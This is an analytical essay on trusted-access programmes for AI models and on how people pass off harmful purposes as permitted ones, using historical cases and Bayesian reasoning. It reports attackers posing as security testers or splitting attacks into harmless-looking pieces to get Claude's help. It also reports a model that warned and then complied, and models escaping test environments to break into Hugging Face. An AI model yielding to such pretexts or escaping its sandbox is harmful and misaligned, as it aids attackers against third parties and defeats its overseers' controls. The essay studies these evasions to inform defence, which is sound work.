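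Customers may use the programme only for "Approved Use Cases", which are "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" such as real-world security testing and vulnerability research. Other uses are refused by default. The approved use cases exclude anything that may cause harm, disruption or unauthorised access. "Cyber Abuse" includes unauthorised access, stealing passwords or data, malware, deceiving people into giving up access, and helping sanctioned organisations or known attackers.

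As in the European Health Data Space, one activity can seem to fit both lists. An analyst who takes apart a computer virus to learn how it spreads is working with malware, and a tester who imitates a criminal may write a deceptive email. The terms therefore exempt defensive, educational and research work from the definition of abuse, unless it enables real-world harm, targets live systems without authorisation or gives actionable help to abusers.

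OpenAI's November rules define abuse more briefly, as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use activity done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. If a hospital allows a firm to test its website and the firm then probes the patient database, probing the database is abuse even if the firm means well.

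The programmer who wants a list of flaws for a lawsuit owns the server, so the search is authorised and isn't abuse. It is less clear whether proving something in court counts as a "defensive" security purpose. The general wording would let OpenAI approve the request, while a list confined to repair and routine testing would not.

The terms also require the customer to guarantee that its application is true, report any material change, and take responsibility for everything done with its approved accounts. A false statement is a serious breach of contract. If somebody misuses the accounts and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs without the usual limit on its liability, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. Lying to obtain a credit report can lead to prison under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but OpenAI has to rely mainly on its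 contract, which will deter a bank much more than a shell company with no assets.

Government users accept narrower terms. They may do only defensive work for an approved government mission or for infrastructure that a government has recognised as needing protection, and they may not conduct offensive operations. A contractor can use this access to protect the agency it works for, but not its own offices.

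### Biology

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the less capable Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still sends life-science research to Opus models, although Anthropic says its latest safeguards interrupt harmless questions about medicine and basic biology 85% less often than the first version.

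Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, announced in September, gives professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, so the programme changes what the model will help with, not its capabilities. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it was announced. According to R&D World, it was then open by invitation to selected American organisations. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

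Approval reportedly lasts a year for a team's standard work and six months for a single high-risk project, though neither period appears in Anthropic's September announcement. If those are the terms, the project approvals come closer to a permitted-purpose rule than anything in the cybersecurity programmes. A reviewer could compare a scientist's requests with one protocol, and could ask questions again after six months.

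In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many medicines. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, across 12 targets, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. The results suggest that a drug company without access to Mythos 5.1 would lose part of that advantage, although Opus 5 could still help with some of the work.

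OpenAI similarly offers trust-based access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of its services for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company calls this approach conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards create a lot of friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

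Both companies accept individuals at the lowest level of their cybersecurity programmes, while these biology programmes are aimed at organisations. The difference makes sense because closing an account after the first harmful answer would be too late for something like the virus experiment. Developers therefore have to check applicants before granting access, and an institution with a biosafety committee gives them something to check.

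### How the programmes changed in 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. In April, Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model. It withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies a preview so they could strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Choosing partners by hand is fairly safe, but no company could do it for every hospital and open-source project that needs protecting.

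In June, the US government blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their release. Anthropic could not immediately verify its users' identities, so it withdrew both models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Every application to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme now includes an identity check.

In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* already had two levels of approval. It offered most defenders GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and it offered a preview of the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing. At the time, OpenAI asked customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November, customers could turn on access for particular projects and users, which is much easier for a company that also sells products built on OpenAI's models.

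Anthropic's programme had only one level in July, and it covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. In late August the company widened defenders' access to Mythos 5, partly through cybersecurity companies, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports. In October it introduced the three tiers, which let it approve a malware analyst in days while looking much harder at somebody who wanted to test a power grid. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without reapplying.

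Much of the extra caution is probably due to more capable models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, tested with its cybersecurity safeguards off, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The model still fell within the lower risk category in Anthropic's own framework.

The models' own behaviour also caused concern after OpenAI's models escaped from test environments during the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An approved tester with an honest purpose might therefore still do damage if the model attacks something outside the agreed limits. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its new model partly on a simulation of that incident, to make it better at following instructions about what it may access. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when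 somebody requests high-risk actions. OpenAI released it in November to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

### What is known about the results

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the number of applications, approvals or expulsions in the rules for its cybersecurity programmes. Demand seems high, since Anthropic says it is making Red Team reviews take longer than the two-week target. The company said in July that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

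The evidence is better for people who haven't joined. Anthropic says users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's. Part of that drop comes from the decision to let everyone search for flaws, so some requests that were once correctly blocked are now allowed. The drop therefore doesn't mean the classifiers are 60% more accurate.

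Most evidence of benefit comes from companies with something to sell. According to SecurityBrief, the chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode said that verified access let its teams reason about attacks as deeply as an attacker would, giving customers a more accurate picture of their risks. That is plausible, but the statement included no figures. OpenAI has been more specific about GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson reports that officials credited the model with finding at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and developing exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who have patched them. These results are strong evidence of what the model can do for defenders, but they don't show how much approved customers have achieved with it.

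OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Some people will also avoid the programmes and seek help through ordinary accounts. In September, the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described researchers who had hidden their location and the aim of their work. One used an automatically generated account and connected from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. Anthropic cut off their access after noticing a pattern in their activity. Individual requests might not have revealed this pattern, because each could look legitimate.

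## How do people pass off one purpose as another?

The researchers whom Anthropic cut off had hidden the aim of their project, which is only one way to get around a permitted-purpose rule. If an AI developer allows people to test the security of systems they own or are authorized to test, for example, people could abuse that permission in at least five ways.

| Abuse | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | A criminal claims to work for a testing firm |
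| Stretched category | A real firm probes far more systems than its research needs |
| Changed purpose | A tester finds a flaw for a client, then decides to sell it |
| Resale | An approved firm rents its account to strangers |
| Divided project | A criminal asks for an attack in small pieces that each look harmless |

An identity check might expose a criminal who claims to work for a testing firm, but not a real tester who later decides to sell a flaw. People can get around prohibitions in a different way, by changing what they make or do just enough to fall outside the list.

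### False businesses at ChoicePoint

The American data broker ChoicePoint sold personal information, including credit histories and Social Security numbers, to more than 50,000 businesses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allowed it to supply credit reports only for listed purposes. Thieves posed as small businesses that had such purposes, and ChoicePoint accepted them as customers. According to Fox News' *ChoicePoint to Pay $15M in Customer Data Theft Settlement*, the company discovered the breach more than four months before disclosing it in February 2005. The thieves compromised the records of more than 163,000 people, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed.

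The FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that ChoicePoint had missed some obvious warnings:

- Applicants lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses.
- Some applicants used fax machines in public places to send several applications for supposedly separate companies.
- Law enforcement subpoenas alerted ChoicePoint to fraud going back to 2001, but it neither tightened its approvals nor started monitoring its customers.

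ChoicePoint had told the public that every customer went through "a rigorous credentialing process". The FTC charged it with making misleading statements and with failing to verify who its customers were and how they intended to use the reports.

None of the warnings came from the stated purposes. Anyone can write "lending" on a form, but someone posing as a lender also needs an address, a history and some sign of doing business. Only someone who compared applications would have noticed several of the clues, since a single fax from a copy shop proves very little.

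In the 2006 settlement, ChoicePoint did not admit breaking the law but agreed to pay $5 million in compensation and a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history. The court order required it to verify applicants' identities, visit some of their premises and audit how customers used the reports. A site visit would expose a mail drop, while an audit could also catch a real business that had lied about its purpose or changed it later. An independent assessor had to examine the company's data security every two years until 2026.

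How well these measures worked is unclear, because no published figures compare false applications before and after the order. The FTC later took further action against ChoicePoint over another breached database, so better customer screening had not solved all of its security problems.

### Japan's scientific whaling

The ChoicePoint thieves had no permitted purpose. Japan's Antarctic whaling was a harder case because the government employed scientists who did some real research.

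The 1946 whaling convention lets a member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the treaty's other restrictions, and the government may let the whalers sell the meat. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, which administers the treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began research whaling the following season.

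The first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales to 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that the research exemption did not cover JARPA II.

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) first dealt with who decides. Japan had issued its own permits, but the court held that the purpose of the killing could not depend simply on the opinion of the government that authorised it. It then applied a test with two parts:

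1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Are its design and implementation, including the number of whales it kills, reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The test lets judges avoid several questions they would struggle to answer. The court did not define scientific research, decide whether Japan's research questions were worth asking, or try to establish what individual officials really wanted. Officials could have other motives as long as the research objectives alone justified the programme. Japan could also sell the meat, but it could not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

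Suppose a programme needs 400 whales to answer its research questions, but its permit allows 850. The government then has to explain the other 450, and neither a sincere love of science nor a need for funds adequately explains them.

Japan passed the first part of the test and failed the second, largely because of its own figures.

| | Annual target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whales | 850 | 853 killed in the first season, about 450 in several later ones and 103 in 2012–13 |
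| Fin whales | 50 | 18 killed in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whales | 50 | None killed |

Political and practical obstacles explained much of the shortfall in Japan's catches. But Japan kept the same targets and objectives year after year, while maintaining that it could get meaningful results from much smaller catches. The International Court of Justice reasoned that if this was true, the targets were larger than the research required.

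Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The two programmes had similar objectives, so it was hard to explain why the second needed twice as many minke whales. Japan had launched the second before the Whaling Commission's scientists finished reviewing the first. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living animals. Expert witnesses for both countries agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it calculated the minke target. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it wanted. After killing about 3,600 minke whales under the second programme, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

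The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for that programme.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* calls it contradictory to accept that the activities were scientific research and then deny that the permits were for that purpose. But an activity can be partly research and still go well beyond what the research needs. Yusuf's other objection, that reviewing a research plan was a job for the Whaling Commission's scientists, is stronger, because judges could easily go wrong if they had to choose between rival statistical methods. In this case, though, they relied mostly on inconsistencies between Japan's targets, catches and explanations, which a court is well able to assess.

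In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014), members recognised the court's criteria as relevant to their reviews of research permits. The ruling ended one use of the exemption, but Japan started a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the commission and its treaty and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The reasonableness test would suit other permissions too. A firm that says it is testing one hospital's network has no obvious reason to ask an AI model about the networks of 200 other organisations. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires the quantity of a chemical to fit the stated peaceful purpose.

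### Drugs "for research use only"

A seller can also use a research label that neither the seller nor the buyer believes. American companies may supply chemicals to laboratories without the approval medicines need, and some have used this exemption to sell retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug, to the public. On their websites, they warn that the product is "for research use only" while advertising its supposed health benefits.

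The FDA judges these peptides by the seller's whole conduct. In a warning letter to Prime Sciences, quoted by RAPS (2026), the agency acknowledged the research-only labels but found from the company's website that the company intended the products as drugs for people. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's certification system would be little use here because, unlike ChoicePoint, which had an interest in preventing theft, a peptide seller profits from asking its customers no questions and would readily accept a signed promise from each of them.

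Warning letters have not achieved much. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) counted 14 letters that the FDA had sent to retatrutide sellers since 2024. By May 2026, 11 of the 14 companies were still advertising retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and eight were still selling retatrutide itself. The FDA has continued to send letters, including *Gram Peptides MARCS-CMS 721806* (2026) in March and *Royal Peptides LLC MARCS-CMS 734884* (2026) in August. A seller loses little by ignoring a letter unless a seizure or prosecution follows.

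### Attackers who say they are testers

Security testing is an attractive pretext because it explains nearly everything an attacker might ask for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company believes was Chinese state-sponsored, that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was helping with defensive tests. In November 2025, Google reported that people had used similar pretexts with its Gemini model, posing as security researchers or as students in a hacking competition.

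Another attacker used Claude against Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025. SC Media reports that the attacker presented the work as a hunt for bugs and stole 150 gigabytes of data. The stolen data included tax and voter information, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes researchers who found that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

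Sometimes the claim to be a tester is true. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes an extortionist who claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000. The payments came from two of the companies the extortionist had broken into and extorted. A record of bounties is therefore good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of honesty.

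The same report describes a false end use. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for German-made magnetic sensors that a Chinese distributor could supply. The manager said a Russian customer needed them for civilian biomedical work, but also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls. An export official would normally see only the version intended for suppliers, but the AI developer could see both because the manager had used Claude for the cover story and the internal paperwork.

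Users also stretch categories. A Russian operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to help score staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring.

### Changed purposes and resale

A request made honestly for one purpose can later be reused for another. People who used models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, for example, submitted their conversations and code to get answers. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved many of these exchanges and sent them to Claude to train its own models on the replies. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 such requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. The material included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users.

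Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned this from the beginning and offered a free trial to attract developers whose conversations it could use. Anthropic competes with Xiaomi and is guessing at its motives. Outsiders who see a company use data for a new purpose usually can't tell whether it changed its mind or lied at the start. The GDPR's compatibility test applies in either case.

A customer can pass the checks and then resell the product to someone else. Smugglers do this with AI chips, which they buy through front companies. Reselling access to a model is easier because nothing has to cross a border. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them used Claude to write an entire grant application for research on relatives of the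 smallpox virus.

Resellers may have purposes of their own. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a company that had no visible connection to MiniMax and sold access to only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations and train its own models on them. If so, the arrangement combined a false identity, resale and a change of purpose.

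Many people who buy from resellers just want a product that isn't sold in their country. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A false location is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence that the work is harmful.

### Projects in innocent pieces

The group that attacked about thirty organisations also split its work into small, innocent-looking tasks and hid the overall plan from Claude. The Moscow procurement manager's requests for price quotes and tender documents were just as ordinary when seen one at a time. Anthropic says this makes such misuse particularly hard to spot.

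Governments have used the same approach on people. Anthropic compares these cases with Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after a promotion. If asked to state the purpose of their work, even under oath, such researchers would have answered honestly without revealing the weapons programme.

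A developer has a better chance of detecting an attack split across several requests if it considers them together. Suppose 1% of the people who use a model for security work are attackers, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to make each of five requests. After one request, the odds that the user is an attacker are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. If the requests are independent evidence, the odds after all five are 2⁵ to 99, a probability of about 24%. The earlier threshold for refusing the login-page check was 9.1%, so the developer would allow one request but refuse the full set.

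An attacker who spreads the five requests over five accounts brings each back to 2%. Detecting a divided project therefore depends on recognising that several accounts belong to one person, much as ChoicePoint needed to notice that several companies shared a fax machine.

### How drug makers avoided a list

People don't need any of these deceptions when a prohibition doesn't cover their product. For decades, Britain controlled recreational drugs mainly by listing them under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Manufacturers altered the molecules slightly, and shops openly sold the results as "legal highs". Whenever the government banned one, a substitute could replace it.

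The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made prohibition the default. Since May of that year, it has been illegal to make or supply, for human consumption, almost any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines, along with activities such as healthcare and research. The older law still covers drugs on the 1971 list. Simply possessing a substance covered by the new Act is not an offence, except in prison.

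Several defendants accused of supplying nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, soon argued that it was exempt from the new Act as a medicine, since hospitals use it for pain relief. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because nobody had made their canisters for medical use, and the defendants intended to supply them purely for recreation. The defendants were trying to stretch a permitted category, as Japan had done with research, whereas a seller under the old list might have looked for a gas that the law didn't mention.

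The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) examined what had happened in the first two years or so. One of the Act's aims had been to end what officials called a game of "cat and mouse" with manufacturers. The results were mixed:

| What improved | What did not |
|---|---|
| 332 retailers stopped selling the drugs, and 31 specialist shops closed | Street dealers took over much of the trade |
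| Use fell considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24 | Use continued or grew in prisons, and did not change significantly among under-16s |
| Related deaths fell in England and Wales | Related deaths rose significantly in Scotland |
| Legitimate trade in exempt products showed no sign of harm | New substances kept appearing |

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, a campaign group that favours legal regulation of drugs, read the same document as an admission of failure. Its *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) stressed that sales had moved to street dealers and that the cat-and-mouse game had continued.

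Both readings have some support, because the Act affected shops and inventors differently. Physical shops could no longer sell a new drug on the grounds that it wasn't on a list, but chemists still had reasons to invent one. The 1971 law carries heavier penalties than the new Act, so keeping a drug off the old list remained worthwhile, and other countries still relied on their own lists. The review also warns that its evidence on new substances comes from a small number of samples. Because the ban covered the whole country at once, researchers had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

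The government still needed lists after the general ban. Within about six months, it had moved a large family of synthetic cannabis substitutes onto the 1971 list, which made possession illegal. It did the same with nitrous oxide in 2023. A general ban is also harder to enforce, since prosecutors may have to prove that a new substance affects the mind, while under a list they only need to identify it.

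AI developers face a similar problem in biology. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. Two researchers in its 2026 report used Claude to study or redesign toxins, including new compounds that were not on any list of known weapons, and the classifiers let most of the work through. Anthropic does not accuse either researcher of intending harm, and one explicitly aimed to develop painkillers. But the company concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Britain took roughly the same step in 2016, when it moved from a list of known dangers to a broad restriction with approved exceptions. Trusted user programmes are likely to lead more people to claim that they fit an exception.

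### Which remedies worked

Under a permitted-purpose rule, people gain by misdescribing themselves or their work, while under a prohibition they gain by changing the work slightly or finding a supplier with weaker rules.

The remedies that worked best didn't depend on anyone believing a stated purpose. The whaling judges compared the size of the programme with its aims, without having to decide whether Japan was sincere. But their ruling came more than eight years after JARPA II began. An AI developer that keeps records of what each account does could make the same comparison in minutes.

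Limits on content also worked well. One researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because its classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that this help was mostly clerical. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. As with the drug trade's move to the street, restricting one supplier does less good if customers can easily switch to another.

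Banning accounts was the least effective measure. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts.

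A ban deters people only if a new account costs them more than the old one was worth. An attacker who earned $500 from a $20 account loses little if they can buy another for the same price. This is a strong argument for some of the requirements of verified access programmes, such as a business registration at least a year old. An expelled firm can't replace that registration immediately unless someone has set up a shell company in advance or is willing to sell an old one.

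## Can a model tell whether a claimed purpose is true?

A year-old business registration is useful evidence because a criminal can't easily produce one. A sentence such as "I'm testing my own server" is much weaker, since anyone can type it. If honest and dishonest users send identical text, a model can't tell them apart from the text alone. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) make the same general point about hidden intentions in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*. Even a more capable model or a human investigator would need evidence from outside the text.

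### How much a claim is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of honesty afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of honest users who supply the evidence ÷ share of dishonest users who supply it).

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask for help with an exploit are criminals. The odds that a given person is honest are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. Anyone can claim to be testing their own server, so honest people and criminals make the claim at the same rate, and the odds stay at 49 to 1.

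Now suppose the developer asks for a document, such as a letter of authorisation from the system's owner that it can check. If 60% of honest users and 2% of criminals can supply one, the odds rise thirtyfold, to 1,470 to 1. (All these figures are invented.)

| Group | Honest | Criminals | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| People who type the sentence | 980 | 20 | 2% |
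| People who supply the letter | 588 | 0.4 | 0.07% |
| People who can't supply it | 392 | 19.6 | 4.8% |

With the earlier figures for a serious security flaw ($10,000 of benefit, $1 million of damage and a refusal threshold of about 1%), helping all 1,000 people would do about $10.2 million more harm than good. Helping only those with a letter would produce a net benefit of about $5.5 million. But requiring a letter shuts out 40% of the honest users and makes them look more suspicious.

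An unsupported claim may be informative at first. If 50% of honest testers mention a client and only 10% of criminals do, mentioning one multiplies the odds that the user is honest by five. Once criminals learn that mentioning a client works, they all do it, and it is no longer evidence of honesty. An elaborate justification can even count against someone. If 90% of criminals volunteer one and only 30% of honest users do, it triples the odds of misuse.

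A stated harmful purpose is more reliable evidence of intent than a stated harmless one. People with legitimate aims rarely write that they want to break into a rival's email, so a model can take such a statement seriously without supporting documents. This is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that nobody in its cybersecurity programme, at any tier, gets help with a request that states malicious intent.

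### What it means to act for a purpose

Before checking a claimed purpose, a developer needs to know what would make it true. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) points out that privacy software usually treats a purpose as just a label. A hospital database might accept the word "treatment" without defining what treatment involves. According to the paper, enforcement means checking both that the user may take the action for the stated purpose and that the user can achieve that purpose.

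*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes a formal definition in which an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The paper's main example is a hospital doctor who X-rays a patient and then sends the record to a private practice with a special technique for analysing X-rays. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment. The doctor says the practice's analysis was needed for a diagnosis, but also owns the practice and profits from the referral.

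Under the definition, sending the record can be for treatment even if the practice finds nothing, as long as there was some chance that it would. Sending it also does not have to be the only way to reach a diagnosis, since the doctor might have ordered a different scan instead. But sending the record is not for treatment if it is redundant, as when the X-ray already shows what is wrong and a second opinion would add nothing. The doctor could then drop the referral from the plan and still reach the same diagnosis.

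The mathematics comes from a standard model of planning called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (such as "the X-ray is unclear"), a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A purpose is a function r(s, a) that scores how well action a serves it in state s. Someone who plans for that purpose chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

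where rᵢ is the score at step i, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. The authors also exclude plans with redundant steps.

In their example, the doctor can diagnose 90% of patients directly from the X-ray. The other 10% need the practice's analysis, which works 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12, and sending the record first multiplies that score by γ. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis scores 12, while sending the record first reduces this to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record has an expected score of 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64, which is better than giving up. A doctor who cares only about treatment therefore sends the record only when the X-ray is unclear.

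Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their definition matches ordinary usage. They paid people online 50 cents each to read four versions of a story about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. The hospital's policy allowed sharing only for treatment. After excluding participants who got basic facts about the stories wrong, they had 187 sets of answers.

| Case worker's only goal | Result of treatment | Participants who said the case worker obeyed the policy |
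|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | Success | 97% |
| Treating the patient | Failure | 95% |
| Saving the hospital money | Success | 24% |
| Saving the hospital money | Failure | 17% |

Most people evidently judge purpose by the plan rather than the result. The stories may have encouraged this by stating the plan. An AI developer never has that information, because only the user knows what the user is planning.

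A later report, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013), extended the theory from actions to the use of information. That version is closer to the situation of an AI developer, whose product is mostly information.

### Auditing a plan from its traces

An auditor can't see the doctor's plan but can see the hospital's records. Tschantz and colleagues designed an audit that works as follows:

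1. The auditor builds a model of the choices the doctor faced.
2. A program works out everything that somebody planning only for treatment might have done.
3. The program compares this with what the doctor did.

If the doctor sent a clear X-ray to the private practice, the records match no plan aimed only at treatment, and the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, the audit is inconclusive, because a doctor interested only in treatment and one interested only in the fee would both have sent it. The authors call this "tenable deniability".

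The audit gives different results for permitted-purpose rules, such as "only for treatment", and for prohibitions, such as "not for profit".

| Rule | If the records fit the purpose it names | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Inconclusive | The doctor broke the rule |
| Not for profit | Inconclusive | The doctor obeyed the rule |

An auditor can therefore prove that someone broke the permitted-purpose rule but not that they followed it, and the reverse is true for the prohibition. The authors suggest that auditors enforcing a prohibition save time by focusing on records that fit the forbidden purpose but no permitted one.

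Tschantz and colleagues are not very troubled by the inconclusive cases because, they say, the doctor is at worst doing the right thing for the wrong reason. That is reasonable in a hospital, where the patient needed the referral whatever the doctor's motive. It is much less reassuring for AI, because a tester who wants to repair a server and one who wants to sell its flaws may ask for exactly the same list, and the developer's records would not show the sale.

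The method also has practical problems. Somebody has to model every choice the person had, and the calculation assumes perfect planning, so it cannot distinguish a tired doctor who sends a clear X-ray by mistake from a greedy one. The models also grow quickly. In another example, about doctors reading shared medical records, a model needed 1,088 states if the doctor remembered two previous actions and 16,250 for three. By the paper's formula, four would need 287,712. One check of the 16,250-state model took between about four and 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time.

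Such calculations may be more useful for writing rules in advance than for judging people afterwards. In the shared-records example, the doctor can prepare for future patients either by reading their records or by studying general medicine. If the chance of treating a particular patient is 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record is justified only if it improves treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying does. A hospital could simply tell doctors not to open a record unless they have some reason to expect to treat the patient. Similarly, an AI developer could work out which kinds of help an authorised tester normally needs, without modelling every user.

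### Asking for details

A model can most easily check a claimed purpose by asking questions. If a user claims to be testing a client's website, the model can ask which systems the client agreed to have tested, when the test ends and who will receive the report. It can then look for contradictions, such as an end date that has already passed or a request that couldn't help with the stated task.

Asking users about their purpose catches careless liars. But *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by the AI security company Irregular, notes that people can easily change their stated intent, for example by adding that they want to find bugs in their own system. They can also invent a client and an end date, and another AI model can write them a consistent story in seconds. Suppose the chance of misuse is 2%, and 95% of honest users and 80% of criminals can answer the questions convincingly. Passing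 then lowers the chance of misuse only to about 1.7%.

A request can also seem to contradict the user's claimed purpose when it doesn't. Companies hire testers to see whether their security staff will notice an intruder, so a real tester might ask how to avoid alerting the system's owner. The model would need to know whether the contract allows this, and it has only the user's description of the contract.

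### Giving only what the purpose needs

A model can limit the damage from a false claim without deciding whether the claim is true. It can apply the test for redundancy in the doctor's plan and leave out any part of an answer if the rest would serve the stated purpose just as well.

A programmer who wants to show in a lawsuit that a former business partner could have broken into a server needs a description of the flaw, the dates when it was present, and an explanation of who could have reached it. An automatic tool for breaking in would add little to the case, so withholding it would barely affect an honest programmer but would deny a dishonest one the most useful part of the help.

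In the error-cost formula, this approach reduces the harm H and leaves the chance of misuse q unchanged. Suppose a limited answer keeps $9,000 of the $10,000 benefit but cuts the possible damage from $1 million to $100,000. The chance of misuse above which the developer would refuse rises from about 1% to 8.3%. At a 2% chance of misuse, the developer would therefore give the limited answer, even with no evidence about the user.

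Withholding the dangerous part of an answer works less well when the user needs that part. A penetration tester may have to run a working exploit to convince a client that a flaw is serious. People can also collect the missing pieces in separate conversations, giving a different purpose each time.

### Everyone who might send the request

A model can also consider everyone likely to send the same message, as Askell and colleagues advise. A stated reason can still shift the judgement in either direction. Under the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, for example, Claude might give more latitude to a user who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor. It should still bear in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around safeguards. The constitution does not fully apply to some models that Anthropic builds for specialised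 uses.

The setting is often better evidence of a user's purpose than the user's own claim. A public chatbot and a hospital's staff software may receive the same question about lethal doses, but from different groups of people, since every user of the hospital's software has logged in as an employee.

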